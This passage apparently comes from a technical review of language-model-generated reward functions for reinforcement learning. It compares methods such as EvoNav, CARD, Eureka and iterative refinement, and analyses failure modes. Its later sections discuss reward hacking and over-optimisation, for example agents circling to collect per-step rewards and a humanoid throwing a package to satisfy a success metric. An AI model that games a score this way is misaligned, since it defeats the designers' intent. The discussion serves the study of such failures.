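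The speed is also uncertain. Under the published algorithm and settings, each function that survives the filter gets at least ten tuning runs. A total of 15 runs would be enough for only one of the 16 functions, so the count may omit some of the tuning.

### Three stages of increasing cost

Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, designed rewards for a robot that crosses a 12-metre square among up to 20 moving people. Their system keeps eight candidates and evaluates them in three stages:

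| Stage | Evaluation | Rounds | Training steps in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Rank correlation on recorded trajectories | 10 | 0 |
| II | A small policy, trained for 8,000 steps | 16 | About 1 million |
| III | A full policy, trained for 10 million steps | 3 | 240 million |

Stage I uses 100 recorded scenarios with ten trajectories each. At every frame, a fixed rule ranks the ten trajectories by success, then progress, then collisions. The system also ranks them by the reward they have collected under the candidate function. The candidate's score is the average agreement between the two rankings:

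Score = (1/M) Σⱼ (1/Fⱼ) Σ_f ρ(rank by rule, rank by reward).

M is the number of scenarios, Fⱼ is the number of frames in scenario j, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed orders. With four trajectories, swapping the top two gives ρ = 0.8. The language model uses the scores to mutate and recombine the functions, and each round takes minutes on an ordinary processor. In stages II and III, the model rewrites each function after receiving measures such as success rate and travel time.

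Zhao and colleagues compared the resulting policies in scenes where people can change their destination:

| Reward function | Success | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written (CrowdNav++) | 89.4% | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 2.5% |
| EvoNav, stage I only | 90.1% | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| EvoNav, stages I and II | 92.9% | 5.9% | 1.4% |
| EvoNav, all stages | 93.2% | 4.5% | 2.3% |

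Stage I alone improved on the human reward by less than one point, which is about the size of the reported spread. The short training runs added nearly three points with less than 1% of the training steps used in stage III. Full training then reduced collisions but barely changed the success rate. The final policy also entered people's predicted paths more often than the policy trained with the human reward, with an intrusion score of 7.71 compared with 4.18.

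EvoNav reportedly takes 9.2 GPU hours, compared with 36 for CARD, and no figure is given for Eureka. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the procedures. EvoNav's pseudocode fully trains all eight candidates in each of three rounds, for a total of 24 runs, although the text says that only a small subset reaches full training. If 24 runs fit into 9.2 hours, about 94 would fit into 36 hours, but CARD's original settings require at most three.

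*ORSO* (2024) evaluates reward functions without fixed stages. It repeatedly chooses which one gets the next share of training time, like a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. But a reward function's value changes as its policy learns, so the method has to allow for those that start slowly. The paper reports reward functions comparable to those designed by experts, with up to eight times less compute.

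### Whether the cheap test agrees with full training

All of these shortcuts except duplicate removal assume that a quicker test ranks reward functions roughly as full training would. The papers on CARD, URDP and EvoNav do not report the rank correlation between the two. Zhao and colleagues describe this check and expect correlations above 0.5, but they publish only a plot in which the scores at different stages have similar distributions. The ranking could still change between stages. For example, three candidates that score 80, 85 and 90 in one stage and 90, 85 and 80 in the next have identical score distributions but a rank correlation of −1.

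Ranking tests also don't measure how hard a reward is to learn from. A sparse reward passes CARD's test perfectly, because it rewards every success and no failures. In the key-and-door task, however, agents trained on the sparse reward succeeded only 2.3% of the time. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) scores rewards by how they rank trajectories, and states that it focuses on rewards that agree with the goal, not on rewards that can train policies.

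A reward can also rank every recorded attempt correctly and still favour the wrong behaviour. For example, a robot in a corridor should walk to a goal 4 metres to its right, next to a wall. To its left, the corridor continues for 10 metres. Each attempt lasts 20 steps of up to 1 metre. At every step, the reward is the robot's distance from its starting point in metres, plus 2 if it is at the goal. All the recorded attempts go to the right.

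| Attempt | Recorded? | Total reward | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal and stays | Yes | 108 | 5.40 |
| Stops after 3 metres | Yes | 57 | 2.85 |
| Stops after 1 metre | Yes | 20 | 1.00 |
| Walks to the left end and stays | No | 155 | 7.75 |

The function passes CARD's test, and its rank correlation on the recorded attempts is 1. But during training, the robot will also try going left, where it can get more reward than at the goal, so the best policy under this reward never reaches the goal.

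This mistake is realistic. EvoNav's initial reward function, as printed in the paper, rewards distance from the starting point and includes the goal only as a bonus for arriving. EvoNav's short training runs may catch such faults. CARD adds new attempts to its records after each training run, so once a policy has walked left, the record of that attempt can expose the same fault in later candidates.

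The opposite error is to reject a reward that ranks attempts badly but helps the agent learn. The best reward for Sorg and colleagues' worm-hunting bird mostly favoured actions the bird had not tried recently, so it could rank a bird that wandered above one that ate. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes a similar argument about rewards for language models. Ranking accuracy counts every disagreement with the true reward as harmful, although different errors affect training differently.

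Researchers could estimate how often a search's filter is wrong by training with a few randomly chosen rejected functions. In the drawer example, testing four of the 40 rejects would use 8.4 of the 84 hours saved. Yang and colleagues came closest to such a check when they ran their search without the duplicate filter. The search reached similar success rates but needed more training runs, which suggests that the filter had removed little of value.

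## How often refinement works and why it fails

Published results usually give the best or the average of several searches. Someone who runs a single search on a new task needs to know how likely it is to produce a working reward function. That depends on whether the code runs, whether another attempt at the same task would give a similar result, and whether any gain comes from the feedback or just from more attempts.

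Wang and colleagues used 13 tasks, including the key-and-door grid world, to study how often refinement works and why it fails. Because they used small tasks and few model calls, they could run control experiments that would require far more computation on Eureka's robots.

### One model, 13 tasks

Nine of the tasks are grid-world puzzles from a collection called MiniGrid, and four are robot tasks in MuJoCo. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, writes the reward functions, and PPO trains the policies. In the one-shot condition, the model writes a single function and PPO trains on it. The refined condition works as follows on the puzzles:

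1. The model writes a reward function.
2. PPO trains a policy on it for 500 attempts. This short trial run is called a probe.
3. If the success rate reaches 95%, the refinement ends. Otherwise a program checks the results against a set of warning rules.
4. The model receives its code, the success rate, the average reward, any warnings and a fixed list of mistakes to avoid, and it rewrites the function.
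5. After at most three rewrites, PPO trains a new policy from scratch for 3,000 attempts.

One rule warns of reward hacking when the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. Another warns of weak shaping when the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%. A third warns of stalled learning, but it needs a probe of more than 1,000 attempts, so it never triggers in the standard procedure.

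This loop does not record the best version. After a third rewrite, the new function goes into full training without a probe, so the system cannot catch a bad final rewrite.

The table gives success rates over the last 100 training attempts, except for the two running robots, where it gives the total reward per attempt. Most averages cover ten seeds, each with its own generated function, but the refined results for the running robots cover only six.

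| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5: key, door, goal | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8: the same in a larger grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor: find a key and unlock a room | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup: key, door, box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap: get past lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
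| FourRooms: find a goal across four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| ObstructedMaze: hidden key, blocked door | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup: ball, key, door, box | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MultiRoom-N6: cross six rooms | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Reacher: simple robot arm | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| FetchReach: seven-jointed robot arm | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% |
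| HalfCheetah: running | 1,864 | 2,190 | 2,215 | 2,287 |
| Hopper: hopping | 453 | 485 | 472 | 462 |

The refined functions had a higher average than the one-shot functions on eight of the 13 tasks. Refinement gained more than ten points over both the one-shot function and no shaping on only two tasks, DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor. On DoorKey-5×5 and LavaGap, the one-shot functions had made the agent perform worse than it did with the sparse reward alone, and the gains from refinement mostly made up for that loss. In FourRooms, every shaped reward, including the human-written one, did worse than no shaping.

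On BlockedUnlockPickup and MultiRoom-N6, every average in the table is below 1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that reward shaping alone cannot solve BlockedUnlockPickup. That may be too strong, since a better reward or a training run much longer than 3,000 attempts might still work.

At least one of the ten KeyCorridor runs also failed, which the average doesn't show. Given that average, a standard deviation of 28.5 points and a maximum of 100%, at least one run must have ended at about 32% or lower.

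### Code that runs but misreads the task

Most of the generated code runs, at least on the puzzles. When the prompt described every variable and action, the validator accepted all 80 functions from Haiku 4.5 and all 76 from Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek V4 Pro also produced 80 valid functions, but only after 29 rejected attempts. In 14 of those, the program could not extract a function from the answer, and in 11 the code imported a forbidden module. Validation failures were a bigger problem on the robot tasks, where one experiment with three functions per seed had usable results for only five of ten seeds on HalfCheetah and four of ten on Hopper.

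Code that passes these checks can still train a bad policy. Wang and colleagues read through functions written from a shorter prompt and found two common kinds of failure:

- Reward flooding: the function pays a small amount at every step, and the total drowns out the reward for finishing the task.
- Misunderstood interface: the function uses a variable that doesn't exist or gives an action the wrong meaning. In MiniGrid, for example, action 0 turns the agent left, but a model may take the action numbers for compass directions.

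They also found a few reward functions whose bonuses were too small to guide the agent. Such functions are hard to identify, because a policy that learns nothing looks much the same whether the reward or the training algorithm caused the failure.

A full description of the interface removed the errors that an automatic check can detect, such as invalid action numbers. The check can't detect a valid number used for the wrong action. Flooding is even harder to detect from the code, because it depends on how long the agent can keep collecting the reward.

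### Why two hundredths of a point is too much

Flooding explains the agent that walked in circles for 0.02 per forward step. A reward of r at every step, discounted by γ, has a total value of

r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ).

With r = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 2. The sum reaches 1.73 after 200 steps, so a time limit of a few hundred steps makes little difference. Reaching the goal earns at most 1 point and ends the attempt.

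Once the agent has opened the door and stands next to the goal, it can take the 1 point for finishing or walk away and keep collecting 0.02 per forward step. If a share p of its future steps are forward steps, walking away is worth 2p, which exceeds 1 whenever p is more than half. A lap around a three-by-three block takes eight forward steps and four turns, so p is two thirds and circling forever is worth 1.33. Under this reward, the circling agent's policy is therefore better than finishing.

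A reward of 0.002 per forward step would add up to at most 0.2, so reaching the goal would still be worth more. One-time bonuses also avoid the problem.

One successful refinement on DoorKey-8×8 began with a similar mistake. Haiku's first function gave the agent 0.01 per step for holding the key, which adds up to as much as 1 point by the same formula. The agent succeeded in 29% of the probe attempts. Haiku replaced this reward with one for getting further to the right than before, and success in the next probe rose to 67%. The second rewrite raised the bonuses for the key and the door to 0.5, added more exploration bonuses and reached 78%. The third dropped the exploration bonuses and penalised the agent for 60 steps without movement. Full training with that version reached 99%.

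General-purpose exploration bonuses may also outweigh the rest of the reward. Random network distillation rewards the agent at each step for reaching unfamiliar states. When Wang and colleagues added this bonus to the one-shot rewards, success on DoorKey-8×8 fell from 58.3% to 0.1%. They did not test whether a smaller bonus would have prevented the drop. But when they used the method without a generated reward on DoorKey-5×5, lowering the bonus to the smallest of three settings made it work.

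### A different function or a different training run

The one-shot functions on DoorKey-8×8 averaged a success rate of 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.3 points. If every run had ended at exactly 0% or 100%, the standard deviation would have been about 52. Most runs must therefore have succeeded almost always or almost never.

Two runs can differ because the model wrote different code or because PPO started from a different seed. For a trained policy's performance J and a reward function f, the total variance splits into two parts:

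Var(J) = Var_f(E[J | f]) + E_f(Var[J | f]).

The first part measures how much reward functions differ after averaging out random variation between training runs, and the second measures how much training runs with the same reward function differ.

Wang and colleagues first estimated the effects of the training seed and the reward function separately, holding one fixed while varying the other. Ten training runs on one DoorKey-8×8 function had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, compared with 47.5 points for ten functions trained with the same seed. But a spread as small as 0.3 is possible only if the function leads to almost certain success or almost certain failure. Even a policy with a constant 50% success rate would vary by about 5 points over 100 attempts by chance. A mediocre function could be much more sensitive to the seed.

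A better experiment trained each of five functions with the same five seeds, for 25 runs per task. The table shows the estimated share of the variance from each source, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Task | Reward function | Training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Reacher | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–86) |
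| Hopper | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

The remainder includes functions that work with some seeds and not with others. Only the result for DoorKey-8×8 is reasonably firm. In that environment, one training run is enough to tell a good function from a bad one, and replacing a bad function should help. On Hopper, the best estimate is that the choice of function matters little, so an outer loop that trains each candidate once would often keep one that scored well by chance. But the interval reaches 63%, so a large effect can't be ruled out.

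Results varied widely when Wang and colleagues repeated the standard refinement procedure in small batches for later experiments in the same study. On KeyCorridor, eight batches of three to five runs averaged 18%, 35%, 40%, 53%, 55%, 69%, 71% and 100%. Some of these batches changed or removed the rule for stalled learning, but this couldn't affect the procedure, since the rule never fires in 500 attempts. If each batch was complete, the average over all 34 runs is about 57%, far below the 86.7% of the main experiment.

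Results on DoorKey-8×8 were steadier. Six of its eight batches averaged above 90%. The other two averaged 80% and 66%, and a single failed run in each could explain the lower averages. A user could therefore expect refinement to work most of the time on DoorKey-8×8, but perhaps only slightly more than half the time on KeyCorridor.

### When the warning is wrong

The warning rules are meant to show the model what went wrong. Wang and colleagues tested them by removing one at a time, with three seeds per task. Without the reward-hacking rule, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%. They interpret this as a sign of false alarms, in which the model is warned about a working function and makes it worse by rewriting it.

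The DoorKey-8×8 function, with bonuses of 0.5 each for the key and the door, can easily produce such a false alarm. An agent that has learned to fetch the key and open the door, but rarely finds the goal, earns about 1 point per attempt. Because its average reward is above 0.5 and its success rate is below 20%, the rule reports reward hacking, as it does for the circling agent. But this agent has learned most of the task and might only need a longer training run.

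The three-seed result is weak evidence that this happened on KeyCorridor. Removing the rule for stalled learning should have had no effect, because the rule never fires, yet success there fell from 71% to 18%. The 29-point rise may also be luck. A separate test of the reward threshold is evidence against the explanation. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 should reduce false alarms, but average success on KeyCorridor fell from 53% to 48%. Lowering it to 0.3 should produce more false alarms, but average success rose to 74%.

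Wang and colleagues kept the rule, partly as a safeguard on UnlockPickup. Their results don't support that reason, because success there was 21% with the rule and 25% without it.

The running robots are a much clearer case. Their tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero however well the robot ran. The average reward on HalfCheetah was around 2,000. The rule therefore reported reward hacking after every probe, and Haiku removed useful parts of the reward in response. Wang and colleagues then replaced the rule with one that compares the average reward in the two halves of the probe. It warns if the second half is more than 10% lower or if the two differ by less than 5%.

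The false warnings stopped, but the robots barely improved. On HalfCheetah the average rose from 2,040 to 2,215, about the same as the one-shot function's 2,190, and on Hopper it fell from 525 to 472. Training Hopper on the simulator's own reward for 1,600 attempts instead of 1,000 helped more than any of the rewritten rewards, raising the result from 453 to 882.

### More attempts, more training or better feedback

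Refinement gives the model more tries than one-shot generation, uses up to 1,500 more training attempts, and adds measurements, warnings and advice to the later prompts. Wang and colleagues separated the effects of these differences in further experiments, again with ten seeds for nearly every result.

| Procedure | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One function | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| One function, trained for 4,500 attempts | 57.9% | 54.8% |
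| Refinement with measurements only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Refinement with measurements and the fixed list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Best of three separate functions | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Full refinement | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Longer training did not improve results for the one-shot functions on DoorKey-8×8, but on KeyCorridor it raised their success rate by almost 24 percentage points, more than two fifths of the apparent gain from refinement. Without any shaping, success rates on the two tasks were 4.7% and 12.9% after 4,500 attempts, so training time can't replace a useful reward on either task.

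In the measurements-only version, the prompt gave the success rate and average reward, told Haiku that the results were suboptimal and asked for a better function. This version scored 29 points lower than full refinement on DoorKey-8×8 (95% interval 8 to 54) and 75 points lower on KeyCorridor (56 to 91), where the rewritten functions also did worse than the one-shot functions. The full version's 86.7% on KeyCorridor may be a lucky average, but the measurements-only version's 11.5% is also far below the 57% from the reruns. Haiku evidently can't work out what is wrong with the code from a success rate and an average reward alone.

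Adding the fixed list of mistakes recovered most of the loss. The list is the same for every function and includes a warning against per-step bonuses, an explanation of which number stands for which action, and a note that a bonus of 0.1 may be too small. The differences between this version and full refinement were 10 and 16 points, and both intervals include zero. On DoorKey-8×8, one seed at 1% accounts for nearly the whole gap, since the other nine must have averaged about 97%. With the full warnings, that seed reached 100%. The specific warnings may have caused the improvement, but one case can't show that they would do so regularly.

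The best-of-three procedure uses no feedback in its prompts. Haiku writes three separate functions, PPO trains on each for 500 attempts, and the best one goes on to full training. If each function has a 58.3% chance of solving DoorKey-8×8, the chance that at least one of three does is

1 − (1 − 0.583)³ = 93%,

very close to the observed 92.3%. For KeyCorridor the same calculation gives 67%, somewhat above the observed 60.1%, perhaps because a short probe doesn't always identify the best function. The calculation treats each function as a complete success or a complete failure, which is a fair approximation on DoorKey-8×8 and a rougher one on KeyCorridor.

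Full refinement scored higher than the best of three on both tasks, but neither difference is statistically clear. On UnlockPickup the two procedures tied at 24.3%. The 57% average from the reruns suggests that refinement may have no advantage on KeyCorridor either.

### Giving the advice before the first attempt

If a fixed list of mistakes helps so much, a model could receive it before writing anything. Wang and colleagues gave the one-shot model a full description of the interface and the same general advice as the refining model. This raised Haiku's one-shot success by about 21 points over the basic prompt on both tasks. They then refined the same starting functions and repeated the experiment with two stronger models.

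| Model | Task | One-shot | Refined | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
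| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

None of the six differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but refinement may still have had an effect. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four seeds improved, none got worse and six stayed the same. If each of the four changes were equally likely to be up or down, all four would go the same way in 2 out of 16 cases, giving a p-value of 0.125, which the correction multiplies by six to 0.75. Because only four seeds changed, the test could not have produced a significant result however large the improvements were.

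Among these models, the strongest case for refinement is Opus 5, which reached 99.9% on both tasks. Haiku's results suggest that much of the original gain came from advice the one-shot model never received.

A last experiment tested a small population search. Haiku wrote two functions, and the system probed both and picked the better one. Haiku then revised that function twice, using the measurements and the general advice but no specific warnings. The system probed both revisions and ran full training with the best of the four functions. The search used as many model calls and training attempts as the maximum for ordinary refinement. It averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8, versus 94.6% for refinement, and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, versus 46.5%. Neither difference is statistically clear, but an improvement is plausible because the population search can fall back on an earlier function when a rewrite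 fails.

Wang and colleagues stress that this is not a reproduction of Eureka, which uses larger batches, richer training statistics and a different simulator. Developers of rival systems have come closer by rerunning Eureka, but they changed the language model and sometimes the batch size.

### Repeated sampling in other program searches

Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 reward functions did better than 32 functions generated without refinement. Larger comparisons of the same kind, in other types of program search, were less favourable to the more elaborate methods.

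Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared two methods with ShinkaEvolve. The first samples programs independently and keeps the best. The second shows the model a random selection of its earlier programs that ran, without favouring the high scorers, and asks for new ones. On ten optimisation problems, with 50 programs each, both methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. This comparison resembles reward search because it fixes the number of candidates. On nine mathematical problems, with $20 per method, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and the second method on six.

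In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, the sequential method helped by showing the model earlier programs, even without selecting the best ones. It matched or beat a specialised system called AIDE in six competitions, whereas independent sampling did so in only two.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing of circles in a square in all three runs with expert hints in its prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. When two systems are compared using different prompts, a difference in their results may therefore come from the hints.

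Gideoni and colleagues also showed that noisy scores can make a search overrate its winners. They used several methods to design procedures for answering competition mathematics questions, and scored the procedures on a small set of questions. The winning procedures' accuracy fell by more than 10 points on a new set, while a simple majority vote over repeated answers lost about 5. The new questions were probably harder, but the winners also scored lower in repeated tests on the original set than they had during the search.

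The same thing can happen when a reward search trains each candidate once. If 16 reward functions are equally good and luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 18 points above the average. Gideoni and colleagues recommend testing only the top candidates a second time, more carefully. In reward search, that would mean retraining the best few functions with new seeds before choosing one to revise.

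The number of tokens a search uses also matters. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. Generating a program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens in an evolutionary search, mainly because the prompt contains earlier programs, and 4,000 to 6,000 with independent sampling. With equal numbers of tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 11 of 15 comparisons and by 23% to 28% in three, and lost slightly in one.

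All three large gains were on the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Good solutions improve through many small edits. On the other tasks, a fresh program was often almost as good as a revised one. The comparison somewhat favours sampling, because the analysis stopped while the evolutionary runs were still improving and sampling had nearly levelled off.

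In reward search, training usually costs more than querying the language model, so comparing equal numbers of programs makes more sense. On that basis, Oved and colleagues still found that evolution gained at most 6% outside the Heilbronn problem, where it won by 31% to 33%. A related paper, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), reports that the ranking of evolutionary methods changes with the budget. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single run was the best with 40.

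Evolution did better than prompting alone in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among its users. Each method had ten runs of 64 programs, using Haiku 4.5. Prompting alone gained little after the first few programs, while all the evolutionary versions kept improving.

Even where evolution helps, many of the edits may be wasted. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that about 30% of the lines added during evolutionary searches were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same search. This share grew over time in 118 of 121 runs. On mathematical tasks, tuning the numbers in one intermediate program by Bayesian optimisation often matched or beat the search's final result. If reward code behaves similarly, a few rounds of structural changes followed by separate tuning, as in URDP, could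 replace many of the later rewrites.

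## Over-optimisation: when the score improves and the behaviour does not

A high score at the end of a reward search can be misleading for three reasons, each of which needs a different check. The policy may exploit the reward code, it may exploit the fitness function, or an ordinary reward function may have had a lucky training run.

### Three sources of misleading scores

A policy exploits the reward code when it earns a high reward R without doing the task, as the agent that walked in circles did. The outer loop discards that reward code because its fitness F is low.

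A policy exploits the fitness function when both R and F are high but the behaviour is not what the designer intended. Suppose a robot should push a package to a target, and F measures only where the package ends up. A robot that throws the package to the target scores as well as one that pushes it there, and scores better if throwing works more often. In that case, the outer loop keeps the reward code that led to throwing, and the language model builds on it in the next round.

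A lucky score needs no exploit. Training and testing are both partly random, so the highest of many scores is usually too high.

| | Reward R | F during the search | F after retraining with new seeds | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy exploits the reward code | High | Low | Low | Not met |
| Policy exploits the fitness function | High | High | High | Not met |
| Lucky training run | Varies | High | Lower | Met less often than the score suggests |

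*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a working test for over-optimisation. If Ĵ is the measured score and J is an independent assessment of the same policy, the warning sign between steps t and t + 1 is

Ĵ(π_{t+1}) > Ĵ(π_t) and J(π_{t+1}) < J(π_t).

The paper notes that this test misses exploits that were present from the start and exploits that raise the score without changing quality. For example, a robot that throws the package in every round would show no decline in quality. Researchers therefore need to report both the score and the quality measure, along with how they change.

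### How much luck adds

If n candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed luck, the highest score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean for n = 16 and 2.43 for n = 80. Suppose the average success rate is 50% and luck has a standard deviation of 10 points. The table shows the score that the search would record for its winner and the average score of new policies trained on the same reward function. In the second row, the reward functions also differ in quality, again with a standard deviation of 10 points.

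| | Best of 16: recorded | Best of 16: retrained | Best of 80: recorded | Best of 80: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates equally good | 68% | 50% | 74% | 50% |
| Candidates differ in quality | 75% | 62% | 84% | 67% |

In the second row, quality and luck contribute equally to the spread in scores, so half of the winner's lead is real. Testing 80 candidates instead of 16 exaggerates the result more but still finds a better reward function, so luck alone inflates the score from a longer search without making the behaviour worse.

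Retraining the winner five times, as Ma and colleagues did, removes this bias from the final figure and in this example leaves a standard error of about 4.5 points. It doesn't help during the search, where the choice of which function GPT-4 revises next depends on a single run.

A policy's high score may partly reflect luck in testing. If 80 policies all have a true success rate of 50% and each makes 100 attempts, the highest-scoring one will appear to succeed about 62% of the time. Retesting the chosen policy on new attempts corrects this without any retraining. Luck in training, however, can produce a policy that really is good. Someone who needs only one working policy can keep it, but the same reward function may not produce another.

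New seeds also can't show whether a reward function depends on one learning algorithm. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, ran a controlled observation study in which experts designing shaped rewards by trial and error overfitted them to the training algorithm they were using. The experts also tended to judge how good each action was in each state, although the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time. This habit can easily produce reward flooding.

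A language-model search automates the same trial and error and runs many more trials, so it probably overfits in the same way. Training policies on the winning function with a different algorithm or different settings would test this.

### Why a longer search might make behaviour worse

The argument that reward search will exploit fitness functions has three premises:

1. The fitness function omits part of the intent.
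2. The learning algorithm can reach policies that have a high fitness but don't do what the designer meant.
3. The more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is that one of these policies wins.

The first premise is true of most robot tasks, including the running humanoid that Eureka scored only on forward progress. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the general cause compression. People care about many features of a result, but the evaluator reduces them to a single score, so very different behaviours can score the same.

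For the second premise to hold, PPO or a similar algorithm must find a bad policy with a high score while training on reward code that a language model would plausibly write. This can happen even if nothing in the code refers to the exploit. For example, a robot rewarded for bringing a package closer to its target may discover throwing by accident.

The third premise follows from simple probability if the exploit scores higher than any honest policy. Suppose 2% of candidates lead to such an exploit. The chance that at least one appears among n candidates is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 28% for 16 candidates and 80% for 80, and the search selects an exploit whenever one appears. If honest policies can also reach the maximum score, the candidates tie and the search does not favour the exploit. The danger is greater when F has no upper limit, as with running speed, or when the task is so hard that few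 honest policies succeed.

### When a measure is safe to maximise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when maximising a stand-in for the true goal could lead to a worse result. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. In a reward search, J₁ would be the fitness and J₂ the intent, assuming that someone could write the intent as a reward function.

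Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A stand-in that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A stand-in that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. But this safety disappears if the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room:

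| Policy | Stand-in reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic and bedroom | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Always clean the attic and kitchen, and clean the bedroom 10% of the time | 1.1 | 2.1 |

A proxy reward is hackable if it can give a higher score to a policy that is worse under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when policies can vary continuously, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

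The reason is that the return is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · N_π(s, a),

where N_π(s, a) is the discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s. If two such sums don't rank policies identically, some small change to the visit counts raises one and lowers the other, and a small change of policy can produce it. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the stand-in doesn't help, because they can still vary continuously.

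For a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable stand-in that is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition to correct a gap in the original theorem. A search that trains 80 policies compares a finite set, but the theorem guarantees only that an unhackable stand-in exists, not that the designer's fitness function is one. Nobody knows in advance which 80 policies the search will train, either.

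The theorems cover environments with finitely many states and actions, so they apply to simulated robots only by analogy. The definition of unhackability is also very strict. A robot that solved climate change when asked to wash the dishes would score low on dishwashing and high on what people want. That possibility makes the two rewards hackable, although no training run would find the behaviour. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They describe an earlier experiment in which maximising deliberately flawed stand-in rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The theory shows that bad policies with high scores almost always exist, but only experiments can show how often a search finds them.

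### A robot that throws the package

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) compared task success with how closely the behaviour followed the instructions on 16 simulated tasks. Twelve tasks, from the ManiSkill benchmark, are tabletop tasks for a robot arm. The other four, from HumanoidBench, require a humanoid to push an object, deliver a package, go through a door or make a basketball shot.

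The instruction for the package task is to walk up to the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the goal. The success measure checks only whether the package reaches the goal. Policies trained with Eureka's rewards succeeded 95% of the time by this measure, but they threw the package instead of pushing it. GPT-4.1 gave these policies an alignment score of 0.29 out of 1, based on videos of their behaviour.

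The Reward Design Agent (RDA) adds a check on behaviour to Eureka's loop. It uses GPT-5 as a vision-language model (VLM), which can process images as well as text.

1. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks, seven in the case of the package. It then writes four reward functions for an arm task or eight for a humanoid task, with a component for each subtask.
2. Soft actor-critic, another standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains a policy on each function.
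3. GPT-5 looks at images from three attempts by each policy, together with the values of the reward components. It scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score.
4. The system keeps the function whose policy has the highest average score.
5. GPT-5 may revise one subtask, then uses its explanations to write the next batch. The search runs for five rounds.

In one round on the package task, the humanoid leaned its upper body against the box to move it. GPT-5 scored the subtask of placing both hands on the box at 0.5 and rewrote the subtask to require continuous contact with both palms. It also multiplied the rewards for forward motion and progress by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. A robot that pushed with its chest could then earn little for moving the box.

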